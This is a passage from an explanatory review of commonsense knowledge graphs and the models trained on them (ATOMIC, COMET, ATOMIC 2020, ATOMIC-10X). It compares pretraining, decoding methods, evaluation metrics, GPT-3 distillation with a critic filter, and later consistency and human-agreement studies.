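| xReact | 64.5 | 76.2 | 11.7 |
| xWant | 65.7 | 75.2 | 9.5 |
| xIntent | 58.9 | 68.3 | 9.4 |
| xAttr | 48.0 | 57.5 | 9.4 |
| xEffect | 47.2 | 55.5 | 8.3 |
| xNeed | 59.2 | 64.2 | 5.1 |
| oWant | 40.8 | 44.5 | 3.7 |
| oEffect | 25.9 | 29.0 | 3.1 |
| oReact | 35.4 | 37.7 | 2.3 |
| Average | 49.5 | 56.5 | 7.0 |

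Most of the improvement over the 2018 models therefore came from pretraining, and the new architecture alone added less than two points. Of all the relations, pretraining helped most with PersonX's feelings and least with other people's.

The ConceptNet version shows more clearly what pretraining can add. Mangoes appeared only once in the ConceptNet training data, as something used for salsa. The pretrained model still wrote that a mango is a fruit, while the model without pretraining wrote that it is a spice, a reasonable guess from the salsa example alone.

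A later comparison found that pretraining had a much larger effect. Hwang and colleagues trained BART, another language model, on ATOMIC's successor, ATOMIC 2020, and had workers rate one answer per question. The workers accepted 84.5% of the answers from the pretrained version and 54.9% from a version without pretraining. The graph, the model and the rating method all differ from those in *COMET*, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but in both experiments, models trained only on triples did worse than models first trained on general text.

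### One answer or ten

COMET's best-known result, 77.5%, comes from the same trained model as the 56.5%. Bosselut and colleagues got the higher figure with greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question. They also tried smaller beams and top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the k most probable ones.

| Decoding method | Answers per question | Average (%) | xReact (%) | oReact (%) |
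|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 77.5 | 92.2 | 69.8 |
| Beam search | 2 | 63.3 | 85.8 | 54.2 |
| Beam search | 5 | 57.6 | 78.6 | 45.4 |
| Beam search | 10 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 37.7 |
| Top-5 sampling | 5 | 53.3 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Top-10 sampling | 10 | 43.6 | 72.6 | 37.4 |
| Workers' own answers | varies | 86.2 | 95.2 | 86.1 |

Bosselut and colleagues compare COMET's 77.5% under greedy decoding with the 86.2% for triples that people wrote, and conclude that COMET "approaches human performance". The comparison favours the model because its figure covers only its top answer, while the human figure covers up to four answers from each worker. A worker's fourth idea about how someone might feel is probably weaker than the first.

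The rating tasks also differed. For greedy decoding, workers judged whether a single completed triple was valid. For the other methods, they selected the valid answers from a list. Sap and colleagues had also used the list format for the human answers, and Bosselut and colleagues apparently reused those ratings, since the figures for human answers are identical in both papers.

The results for xNeed are some evidence that the format or the particular group of raters matters. Workers accepted 85.6% of greedy answers, 50.7% of answers from a beam of two and 64.2% from a beam of ten. If quality simply declined as the model gave more answers, the beam of ten should have scored lowest.

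The relevant score depends on the purpose. A program that needs one likely reaction can use greedy decoding. Someone building a graph wants several tails for each head, but when the model produced ten tails per head, nearly half of the judgements were negative. Bosselut and colleagues suggest that people could check the model's output before it enters a graph.

### PersonX's feelings and other people's

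When COMET used greedy decoding, workers accepted 92.2% of its answers about how PersonX feels and 69.8% of its answers about how others feel. They accepted human answers at rates three points higher for PersonX and 16 points higher for others.

With ten answers, the difference between PersonX and others grows to 38 points. Bosselut and colleagues attribute part of this to the requirement to give ten answers, which the 2018 models also faced. A list can include "none" only once, so the other nine answers are wrong for an event that affects nobody else. If "none" were the only right answer for half of the events, even a perfect model could average no more than 55% (100% on one half and 10% on the other). If only 26% of events involved other people, as in Event2Mind, the maximum would be about 33%. COMET scored 37.7%, so either more than 26% of ATOMIC's events affect others or raters accept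 feelings that the original workers would have left out.

This explanation does not cover the greedy results, because a model that gives one answer can give "none" and be right. There are several possible reasons for the remaining 22-point difference, none of which Bosselut and colleagues tested:

- **Unclear reference.** PersonX is always the person who acts, but "others" may be PersonY, a bystander or someone the event does not mention. The model has to settle on a person before it can predict a feeling, and the rater may have someone else in mind.
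- **Competition from "none".** Suppose that, for some event, the model gives "none" a probability of 0.3, "happy" 0.25, "grateful" 0.2 and "thankful" 0.15 (all invented). Greedy decoding outputs "none", although the three pleasant feelings together have twice its probability.
- **Safe answers for PersonX.** People mostly choose what they do, and Event2Mind's workers judged 86% of its events to be deliberate. "Happy" or "satisfied" will therefore often be acceptable for PersonX, even if the model has made little use of the details.

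Questions about other people's feelings may also be inherently harder, but later ratings of human answers suggest that this is at most a small factor. Hwang and colleagues had workers rate random triples from the graphs. The workers accepted 91.3% of ATOMIC's entries for PersonX's feelings and 87.7% of those for others' feelings. In ATOMIC 2020, they accepted a slightly higher share of the entries for others' feelings (91.5%) than for PersonX's (90.8%).

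COMET also does poorly on some inferences about PersonX, the person acting. Its lowest score with greedy decoding was 53.0%, for effects on PersonX, where human answers scored 83.9%. Its answers about what others want to do next scored only three points below the human ones. A general failure to take another person's perspective would not produce this pattern, although GPT-3, a much larger model, later also made more errors about other participants than about the person acting.

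### Less training data

Collecting ATOMIC took a lot of paid work, so it matters how many triples a model needs. Bosselut and colleagues repeated the training with random portions of the data:

| Training data | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.8 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| 100% | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| 100%, without pretraining | 15.2 | 13.2 |

The pretrained model did about as well with a tenth of the triples, or about 71,000, as the model without pretraining did with all of them. Using all of the data instead of half brought almost no improvement. Quality dropped sharply with only 1% of the data.

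Larger models need far fewer examples. In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on just three examples for each of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations. Workers accepted 75.7% of its answers, compared with 86.4% after it trained on the full graph. Sixty-nine triples cannot contain much knowledge about people, so Da and colleagues conclude that this training mainly teaches the model to express what it learned in pretraining.

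*COMET* had people rate the answers, but its experiment with portions of ATOMIC relied on perplexity and BLEU, which measure how closely a model matches the workers' wording. This is a serious limitation when the answer is a feeling.

### Why BLEU is a weak measure of a plausible feeling

The version of BLEU in *ATOMIC* and *COMET* counts single words and pairs of words. In simplified form,

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

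where p₁ is the share of the output's words that occur in a reference answer, p₂ is the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short.

This formula works badly for feelings because they are often one word long. ATOMIC's answers for how others feel when PersonX makes PersonY's coffee include "appreciative" and "grateful". If a model outputs "thankful", no word matches, and it gets the same score as "furious". If it outputs "grateful", p₁ is 1, but a single word contains no pairs for calculating p₂, so without an adjustment this exact match would score zero. Sap and colleagues used a standard adjustment that replaces zeros with a small number, but an exact one-word match still cannot get the maximum score.

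BLEU can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Bosselut and colleagues added tokens marking which relations belong together, for example that xReact and xWant both describe PersonX after the event. BLEU rose by 0.2 points, but the average human rating fell from 56.5% to 53.6%, and the rating for PersonX's feelings fell by ten points.

Da and colleagues compared T5 with three examples per relation to the largest GPT-2 with the full training set. GPT-2 scored much higher on BLEU-1, which counts only single words (40.7 against 24.2), yet workers accepted slightly more of T5's answers (75.7% against 72.5%). A likely reason is that training on a million triples teaches a model how crowdworkers phrase things, which raises BLEU whether or not the inferences get better.

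Sap and colleagues cited *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) to support their own doubts about BLEU. That study compared automatic scores with people's ratings of replies in online conversations, where many replies can be suitable. BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, showed "very weak if any correlation" with the ratings.

BLEU works better when the wording can vary less. *GLUCOSE* (2020), a collection of explanations for events in stories, found a rank correlation of 0.89 between BLEU and human scores. It attributes this partly to its semi-structured rules, which limit how differently people can word the same inference, and partly to judges who had learned about the task. ATOMIC's free text has no such limits, which makes automatic scores unreliable.

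### What counts as a new inference

*COMET* reports that 100% of the model's triples for ATOMIC's test events are new. None of these events occurs in the training data, so any triple about one of them is new, even if its tail is "happy". The encoder-decoders from 2018 also scored 100%.

A stricter measure is the share of outputs whose tail never occurs in the training data. For COMET this was 9.7%, barely more than the 9.5% for the best earlier model. Among COMET's distinct tails, however, 51.2% were new. This share is higher because the model repeats familiar tails many times. For example, if 90 of 100 outputs used ten familiar tails and the other ten each had a different new tail, 10% of the outputs would be new but 50% of the distinct tails would be.

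Tails also recur in *COMET*'s examples. Bosselut and colleagues list 27 randomly chosen triples about events outside the training data, and a human judge accepted 24 of them. In one of the 27, PersonX murders PersonY's wife and wants "to hide the body". Six of the triples describe feelings. Three of these have the tail "happy", which applies to someone who moves house, to others when someone gives birth, and to others when PersonX goes with friends. The other three tails are "satisfied", "proud" and "grateful".

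A new triple can also be trivial because it only rewords a training triple. In *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) examined a popular ConceptNet test set and judged that 87% of its triples were minor rewordings of this kind. For example, the test set had "egg" as a kind of "food", and the training set had it as a "type of food". Bosselut and colleagues used the same test set for their ConceptNet model. The model scored 91.7% in human ratings, but about 41% of its outputs were exact copies of training triples. Scores on ATOMIC are lower but more informative, because its training and test sets contain different events.

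The model can still connect new events to familiar tails. Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, tested this with the largest version of GPT-2 on ATOMIC, ConceptNet and a graph of scientific facts. They kept all test heads out of the training data and separated the test triples by whether the tail had occurred in training. The models did much better on familiar tails. When the researchers removed training triples that shared a tail with the test set, scores on the familiar tails fell, while scores on unfamiliar ones stayed about the same.

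Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues used METEOR, which, like BLEU, compares the output with reference answers. A tail that nobody else wrote probably has unusual wording, so a sensible answer in plainer words would get a low score.

Reusing familiar tails is not in itself a fault when predicting feelings, because people also describe most of their reactions with a small set of words. A good prediction picks the right word for the event, such as "grateful" for PersonY after a favour. Comparing COMET with a program that gives the same common answer, such as "happy", to every event would measure this ability, but the human ratings in *COMET* include no such baseline. It is therefore unclear how much of the 92.2% for PersonX's feelings depends on the event.

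## What ATOMIC 2020 showed about knowledge language models could not express

Once COMET could write inferences about events nobody had annotated, a graph no longer needed to contain every event. Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC 2020, the successor to ATOMIC, on this idea. They argue that no hand-built graph will cover every situation a program might encounter, so researchers should judge a graph by what a language model learns from it. Programs can still look up its entries, but crowdworkers' time is best spent on knowledge that language models do not readily produce by themselves.

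### What went into the graph

ATOMIC 2020 contains 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Relations | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 9 | 923,657 | (X votes for Y, oReact, grateful) |
| Physical entities | 7 | 208,316 | (bread, MadeUpOf, dough) |
| Events | 7 | 199,140 | (X runs out of steam, isBefore, X hits the showers) |

ATOMIC 2020's nine social relations come from ATOMIC. Hwang and colleagues kept all 877,000 of its triples and paid workers to write another 34,000 in the same way.

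They were much more selective with ConceptNet, keeping only 172,000 of its 3.4 million English triples. They dropped synonyms, category statements (a tortilla is a flatbread) and pairs of words that merely occur together, which language models can easily supply. They also removed geographic facts, such as that Shenzhen is in China, because these are not common sense. For three relations, workers checked every triple and took out prejudiced descriptions of people.

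The two largest new relations are ObjectUse and HinderedBy. ObjectUse includes unusual uses as well as normal ones, so a popcorn bucket can hold popcorn or serve as a hat at a costume party. *MMCOMET* (2026) builds on this set of relations for a graph that covers images as well as text.

### HinderedBy

HinderedBy records what could prevent an event. To collect it, the researchers rewrote ATOMIC's events as wishes, such as "PersonX wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers why PersonX couldn't fulfill them. They asked for reasons that were personal (PersonX is allergic to cats), situational (there are no pet stores nearby), and social (PersonX's landlord forbids pets). Workers could not use death as a reason, since it would hinder every goal PersonX might have. They produced 106,658 triples.

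The original ATOMIC could not represent exceptions. ATOMIC 2020 adds the relation HinderedBy, which covers only what could prevent an event. For "PersonX accepts PersonY's apology", a COMET model trained on ATOMIC 2020 generates the obstacle that PersonX may be too angry. No relation covers what could prevent an emotional reaction, such as PersonY's relief after PersonX accepts or someone's enjoyment of a compliment.

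Hindrances also have exceptions. In Hwang and colleagues' example, "X can't read" is a likely obstacle to "X writes stories", unless we know that X has written stories before. They consider such context-dependent knowledge more interesting than certainties, which language models may cover better.

### Four graphs compared

Hwang and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 triples each from ATOMIC 2020, ATOMIC, the commonsense part of ConceptNet, and TransOMCS. A program had produced TransOMCS's 18.5 million triples by analyzing the grammar of sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, Yelp and Reddit. Three workers rated each triple as (1) always or often true, (2) sometimes or likely true, (3) far-fetched or never true, or (4) invalid. The acceptance rate is the share of triples that a majority of workers put in one of the first two categories.

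| Graph | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3 |
| ConceptNet | 88.6 |
| ATOMIC | 88.5 |
| TransOMCS | 41.7 |

ATOMIC 2020 scored slightly higher than ATOMIC overall, but their differences on the relations they share are not statistically significant, so the lead does not show that its social knowledge is better. New relations, including HinderedBy at 96.9%, raised its average. Workers accepted only 65.3% of TransOMCS triples, even among the 1% with the highest confidence scores, so extracting everyday knowledge from text produced many triples, but not very accurate ones.

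The graphs share few triples. Only 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples also occur in ConceptNet, and 0.3% of ConceptNet's occur in ATOMIC. ATOMIC 2020 contains all of ATOMIC and just under half of ConceptNet's commonsense part because it incorporated them, but it contains only 0.3% of TransOMCS.

These percentages probably understate the overlap in knowledge. The comparison ignored capital letters, word endings and common words such as "the", but "grateful" and "thankful" would still count as different. But ATOMIC and ConceptNet mostly cover different subjects, and Hwang and colleagues see the lack of overlap as a sign of how hard it is to cover common sense in general.

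### Small trained models against GPT-3

The next experiment tested the graphs as training material. Hwang and colleagues kept the test heads out of the training data, had each model write one tail for each of 5,000 combinations of head and relation, and used the same rating scale. The results for ATOMIC 2020 were:

| Model | Parameters | Examples it received | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
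| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | none | 36.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 5 per relation, in the prompt | 73.0 |
| COMET on GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 1.08 million, in training | 72.5 |
| COMET on BART | 0.4 billion | 1.08 million, in training | 84.5 |

BART beat GPT-3 by more than 11 points with fewer than 1/400 as many parameters. Hwang and colleagues concluded that high-quality graphs were still valuable even when very large models were available. However, other researchers soon used GPT-3 itself to generate a larger graph and filtered out its mistakes.

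Training helped most with the kinds of knowledge ATOMIC 2020 was designed to collect. It raised GPT2-XL's acceptance rate by 36 points on ATOMIC 2020 and by 24 points on ConceptNet, where the model already did better before this training. On TransOMCS the rate fell slightly, from 28.7% to 26.9%, so training on a large number of poor examples did not help.

The most extreme result was for HinderedBy. Workers accepted 1.3% of the untrained GPT2-XL's answers to 378 questions, or about five, and 85% of the answers from COMET on BART.

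### Five examples or a million

The comparison between BART and GPT-3 fairly tests which model generates better triples, but it is a poor way to tell which encodes more knowledge about people. GPT-3 received five examples of the relation in question, with no change to its parameters. BART trained on more than a million triples, from which it could learn new knowledge, but also what each relation means, how long an answer should be and how crowdworkers tend to word it.

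A model can therefore fail by answering a different question from the one intended. Da and colleagues turned each triple into an unfinished sentence. For PersonX's traits, they used the event followed by "is seen as". Given "PersonX wants to learn how to swim is seen as", GPT-3 generated "a good idea". This finishes the sentence sensibly but describes the plan instead of PersonX, so the raters rejected it. The T5 version of COMET described PersonX as not confident in the water.

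The sentences for HinderedBy were even more awkward, such as the barely grammatical "PersonX adopts a cat is hindered by". Hwang and colleagues probably used similar wording, so the 1.3% may reflect the prompt as much as GPT2-XL's knowledge of obstacles.

Da and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without examples in the prompt. Workers accepted 39.9% of its answers, only three points more than for the far smaller GPT2-XL. With three examples per relation, the rate rose to 71.7%. Three examples contain almost no information about how people react to other events, so most of the improvement must have come from showing the model what kind of answer each relation required.

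### Encoding and expressing

Hwang and colleagues distinguish between encoding knowledge and expressing it. A model encodes knowledge if its parameters contain it in some form, and expresses it if it gives the right answer when asked. GPT2-XL's low score therefore shows a failure to express knowledge, but does not show how much the model encodes.

The ATOMIC 2020 paper argues that language models encode more knowledge than they express. None of the test events appeared as heads in the training triples, so whatever the model had learned about them came from pretraining. The paper suggests that training on a graph may serve less to teach the model knowledge than to teach it an "interface" for putting what it already encodes into words.

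A model could also succeed on new events by learning general patterns from the graph, such as that people who receive help feel grateful, and relying on pretraining only to recognize that a new event involves help. In that case, much of its knowledge about reactions would come from the graph.

### Three tests of the interface hypothesis

Da and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by training models on very little of the graph. T5 scored 75.7% after training on 69 triples, which fits the interface hypothesis well. But GPT2-XL reached only 40.1% with the same number, compared with 72.5% after training on the whole graph. The experiment cannot show whether GPT2-XL had encoded less to begin with or needed more examples to learn the interface.

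The second test concerned the wording of the relations. Da and colleagues trained T5 on 30 examples per relation in three versions:

| How the input represents the relation | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|
| Suitable words, such as "As a result of" the event, "PersonX feels" | 31.9 |
| A new token with no prior meaning | 18.1 |
| Words that belong to a different relation | 15.6 |

Suitable words for a relation helped T5 a great deal, and the wrong words were worse than a meaningless token. The choice of words would hardly matter if the model had to learn every relation from the triples, so T5 evidently already knew what "feels" means and what sort of answer should follow. BLEU is a weak measure of whether a feeling is plausible, but all three versions trained on the same number of triples, and the differences are large.

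For the third test, Da and colleagues looked at which parameters changed in training. For each matrix of parameters, they calculated the average absolute change,

d = (1 / mn) × Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

where m and n are the numbers of rows and columns, and the sum covers all the parameters θ in the matrix. The parameters that changed most were those for attention, especially in the later layers of the decoder, the part of T5 that writes the answer. The feed-forward networks, which process each token separately and which earlier research had identified as a store of knowledge, changed little.

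Da and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to express its knowledge without rewriting it. They point out that a small average can hide large changes to a few important parameters, so this is weaker evidence than the acceptance rates.

The hypothesis also can't fully explain the results. The version of BART without pretraining had no prior knowledge to express, yet workers accepted 54.9% of its answers, compared with 39.9% for GPT-3 without examples. Some of BART's answers may have been safe ones such as "happy", but it must have learned even those from the graph. T5 also scored almost 11 points higher when it trained on the full graph instead of 69 triples. Training on a graph therefore seems to teach both knowledge and a way of expressing it, with the latter mattering more for models that learned more in pretraining.

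Researchers at the time disagreed about whether large language models had commonsense knowledge in the first place. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) found that, without training on the task, neither using larger models nor giving them a few examples was enough to reach human-level performance.

### Facts that newer models encode but fail to recall

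Later research has made the distinction precise for facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the source. They count it as known only if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it, which differ in wording and direction. For example, a model should be able to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

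GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap by another method. In three models, a score calculated from the model's internal state ranked answers to factual questions more accurately than any score based on its outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

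This supports Hwang and colleagues only indirectly, because these are facts that someone wrote down. The test by Calderon and colleagues needs an original passage for the model to continue, and there may not be one for much of what ATOMIC contains, such as how PersonY feels after a compliment.

### Consistency on ATOMIC's own knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of knowledge directly. Their benchmark, CoCo, consists of 39,000 sets of multiple-choice questions that a program generated from ATOMIC. It asks for the same knowledge in three ways:

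1. **Memorization** asks about a single triple. What is the effect on PersonX of playing a football game? The correct option is "feel tired".
2. **Comprehension** replaces the event with a more general one, such as playing a sport or doing something tiring.
3. **Application** combines two or three triples. If football makes PersonX tired, and tired people want a rest, what will PersonX want to do after the game?

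The scores then link the answers to each other. The table compares GPT-4o, the best model in the study, with people who answered a sample of the questions.

| Score | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single triples correct | 79.8 | 90.5 |
| General versions correct, if the single triple was correct | 87.4 | 94.4 |
| Combined questions correct | 65.2 | 87.8 |
| Combined questions correct, if all their single triples were correct | 75.1 | 93.5 |
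| All single triples correct, if the combined question was correct | 49.7 | 90.3 |

GPT-4o could usually generalize its knowledge, but was much less reliable at combining it. It did worst on two-step chains, like the football example. When it answered both single questions correctly, it got the chained question right only 53.9% of the time.

The published scores also let us estimate how much knowing the steps helped. GPT-4o answered 45.5% of all chained questions correctly, and in 63.3% of those cases it also had both steps right. Its accuracy was 53.9% when it had both steps right, so it had both right for about 53% of chains (0.633 × 0.455 / 0.539). On the remaining chains, its accuracy was about 36%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Knowing both steps thus raised its accuracy from about 36% to 54%, a modest benefit.

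Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to identify the main event, state relevant knowledge about it and then draw a conclusion. This raised its accuracy on chains with two known steps from 53.9% to 60.0%.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the test. The options for the effect of a football game are that PersonX gets hurt, sheds tears, feels happy, feels tired or gets angry, and all of these happen to footballers. A model that picks "feels happy" gets no credit for the single triple. If it then correctly answers that PersonX wants a rest, CoCo counts this as a right answer without the necessary knowledge. The chained questions are also hard to read, with phrases like "what PersonX wants to do after the effect on PersonX". But people coped with these flaws much better than GPT-4o did, so the flaws are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

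On single triples, GPT-4o did almost equally well on PersonX's feelings (82.9%) and other people's (82.8%). COMET had a large gap between the two, which GPT-4o perhaps avoided because it chose from given options and did not have to decide who the others were or whether they felt anything. GPT-4o was best at PersonX's intentions (94.0%) and worst at effects on others (71.1%).

GPT-4o is an old model, but later studies have found related problems on other kinds of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rephrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy changed little, but models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models changed their answer in only 28.9–62.6% of cases when the question was negated.

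### Agreement with people and use in other tasks

A model could be consistent and still disagree with most people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compared 35 models, including GPT-5, with 2,046 Americans on 4,407 statements, 697 of them from ATOMIC. Each participant and model was asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. The score combined agreement with the majority opinion and accuracy in predicting that opinion.

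Twenty-five of the models scored below the median participant. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of participants, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third. The statements also included aphorisms and lines from political emails, so the ranking reflects more than the kind of knowledge in ATOMIC.

Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, then scored how widely each statement was shared as common sense. Scores from two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.60. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. Many models were nearly certain of their answers even where people were divided, which is a drawback for representing the range of reactions that ATOMIC's workers described.

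Commonsense benchmark scores also predict performance on some tasks better than on others. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on four commonsense benchmarks and eight tasks that should require the same abilities. The benchmark scores helped predict which models could follow a character's false beliefs, even after accounting for model size and general ability. They poorly predicted which models could recognize sarcasm or tell how a speaker feels, although the test of speakers' feelings had only 31 items.

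## How GPT-3 wrote the ATOMIC-10X graph

In Hwang and colleagues' test, workers accepted 73% of the triples that GPT-3 wrote from five examples, well below the rate for the best model trained on a human-written graph. But a model that is right about three times in four can produce millions of good triples cheaply if a filter removes its mistakes. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) built a graph this way. GPT-3 wrote the events and inferences, a classifier filtered them, and they trained a much smaller language model on what was left. They named the graph ATOMIC-10X because it holds about ten times as many triples as ATOMIC 2020 for the same relations.

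### Passing knowledge on as text

In ordinary knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a large "teacher". Training minimizes the cross-entropy between them:

H(P_t, P_s) = − Σ P_t(y) log P_s(y)

Here P_t(y) and P_s(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to an output y. The sum is easy to compute when there are few possible outputs, such as the labels in a classification task. But a language model can output any string of text, so the sum has too many terms to compute. Outside researchers also didn't have access to GPT-3's full probabilities.

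West and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. The teacher writes many texts, and the student is trained to give those texts a high probability. The loss for each text is −log P_s(y), the same loss used to train COMET, so in practice the method is to fine-tune the student on what the teacher wrote. West and colleagues call it symbolic knowledge distillation because the knowledge passes between the models as readable text. People can count, judge and delete triples in that text, which they could not do with a table of probabilities.

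### From 100 events to 6.5 million triples

The writing went in stages:

1. **Seed events.** The researchers chose 100 good events from ATOMIC 2020. Each prompt was a numbered list of ten of them, picked at random, followed by an empty eleventh item.
2. **New events.** GPT-3's largest version, Davinci, filled in the empty item again and again until it had produced 165,000 different events.
3. **Prompts for relations.** The researchers wrote one prompt for each of seven relations: xIntent, xNeed, xAttr, xReact, xWant, xEffect and HinderedBy. A prompt contained a question, several worked examples and the new event. They used names such as Alex and Chris in place of X and Y, because this improved the answers, and put the placeholders back afterwards.
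4. **Inferences.** Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, wrote ten tails for every event and relation. About 12 million outputs from Davinci would have cost too much.
5. **Cleaning.** The researchers deleted duplicates and fragments such as tails of one or two characters.

GPT-3 generated ten tails for each of seven relations across 165,000 events, or 11.55 million triples in total. Cleaning removed about 44% of them as repetitive or unusable, leaving 6,456,300. In one of the remaining triples, X steals his grandfather's sword and "is punished by his grandfather"; in another, X is not well liked and feels "lonely".

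West and colleagues compare the 165,000 events in ATOMIC-10X with 6,200 in ATOMIC 2020. The second figure seems inconsistent with the 24,313 base events that ATOMIC 2020 took from ATOMIC, but GPT-3 wrote several times as many events by either count. West and colleagues estimate that ATOMIC-10X cost about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple, and that the human-written triples with the same relations cost about $40,000, or roughly six cents each.

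### The critic

Workers accepted 78.5% of this raw output, compared with 86.8% of the human-written triples. To close the gap, the researchers trained a critic, a classifier that predicts whether people would accept a triple. Workers judged 10,000 randomly chosen triples, with one worker per triple. The researchers used 8,000 of these judgements to train the critic, 1,000 to adjust its settings and 1,000 for a final test. They built the critic from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on another dataset to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

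Teacher and critic combine in one formula:

P_t(x) ∝ P_L(x | p) × A(x)

P_L(x | p) is the probability that GPT-3, the "loose teacher", writes the triple x when given the prompt p. A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple and 0 if it rejects it. The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. If GPT-3 wrote three triples with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers) and the critic rejected the last, the other two would then have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. In practice, this means deleting rejected triples from the graph, so the critic can make the collection more accurate but cannot add anything that GPT-3 did not write.

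Some of the rejected triples contain an event or tail that makes little sense by itself, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". Others combine two sensible phrases that contradict each other, as when X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. To see which kind the critic detects, West and colleagues measured how well different versions of it ranked good triples above bad ones. Random ranking scored 79.3 out of 100. A version that considered the event and the tail separately scored 87.1, and the full critic, which also considers how they fit together, scored 94.0. So about half of the full critic's advantage over chance came from spotting awkward phrases, and the rest came from checking whether the inference followed.

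### Accuracy against size

The critic gives each triple a confidence score, and the researchers could choose the minimum score required. The last column of the table is the number of triples multiplied by the acceptance rate.

| Graph | Triples (millions) | Acceptance rate (%) | Acceptable triples (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, same relations | 0.6 | 86.8 | 0.5 |
| ATOMIC-10X, unfiltered | 6.5 | 78.5 | 5.1 |
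| ATOMIC-10X, lightest filter | 5.1 | 88.4 | 4.5 |
| ATOMIC-10X, moderate filter | 4.4 | 91.5 | 4.0 |
| ATOMIC-10X, strict filter | 3.0 | 95.3 | 2.9 |
| ATOMIC-10X, strictest filter | 2.5 | 96.4 | 2.4 |

Removing the worst fifth of the triples was enough to raise the share of acceptable ones above that of the human-written graph. The strictest filter cut the number of unacceptable triples from about 1.4 million to 90,000, but it also removed more than half of the acceptable ones. The remaining graph was still four times the size of the human-written one.

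This compares a filtered graph with an unfiltered one, and a critic can also catch mistakes in human-written triples. In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues trained a separate critic for each source. When each critic kept the better half of its triples, workers accepted 88.7% of the human-written ones and 90.7% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 moved clearly ahead only with much heavier filtering. Workers accepted 100% of its best tenth, while acceptance of the human-written triples stayed at about 90%, but a tenth of this test set is only about 30 triples.

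### A student better than its teacher

The small model was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained copies of it on different graphs and had workers judge the copies' answers to 1,000 combinations of a held-out event and a relation from ATOMIC 2020.

| Model | Acceptance rate of its training triples (%) | Acceptance rate of its answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL without training on triples | – | 45.1 |
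| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | – | 73.3 |
| GPT2-XL trained on ATOMIC 2020 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT2-XL trained on unfiltered ATOMIC-10X | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT2-XL trained after the moderate filter | 91.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT2-XL trained after the strictest filter | 96.4 | 87.5 |

The best student model scored 14 points higher than GPT-3 and six points higher than the model trained on human-written triples. Its advantage over the human-trained model came from the critic's filtering. A student trained on all 6.5 million unfiltered triples scored three points below the human-trained model, while the best student was trained on only the 2.5 million triples that the critic kept.

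Even the student trained on unfiltered data beat GPT-3, which had written all of that data. West and colleagues suggest that training removes some of GPT-3's mistakes and that the student benefits from specializing in one kind of knowledge, but they did not test either idea. They also describe the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, which is true of Davinci, the model that wrote the events, but not of the smaller Curie, which wrote the inferences.

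### A million feelings in 2,000 phrases

ATOMIC-10X contains 1,033,123 xReact triples, more than 16 times as many as the human-written graph. GPT-3 used only about 2,000 different tails in these triples, while the crowdworkers used about 12,000 in theirs.

| Relation | Distinct tails, people | Distinct tails, GPT-3 | Triples per tail, people | Triples per tail, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xReact | 12,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 500 |
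| xAttr | 11,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 110 |
| xIntent | 30,000 | 135,000 | 2 | 7 |
| xEffect | 55,000 | 185,000 | 2 | 6 |
| xWant | 69,000 | 152,000 | 2 | 5 |
| xNeed | 64,000 | 231,000 | 2 | 3 |

(The table omits HinderedBy, because the published number of distinct human-written tails is larger than the number of triples.)

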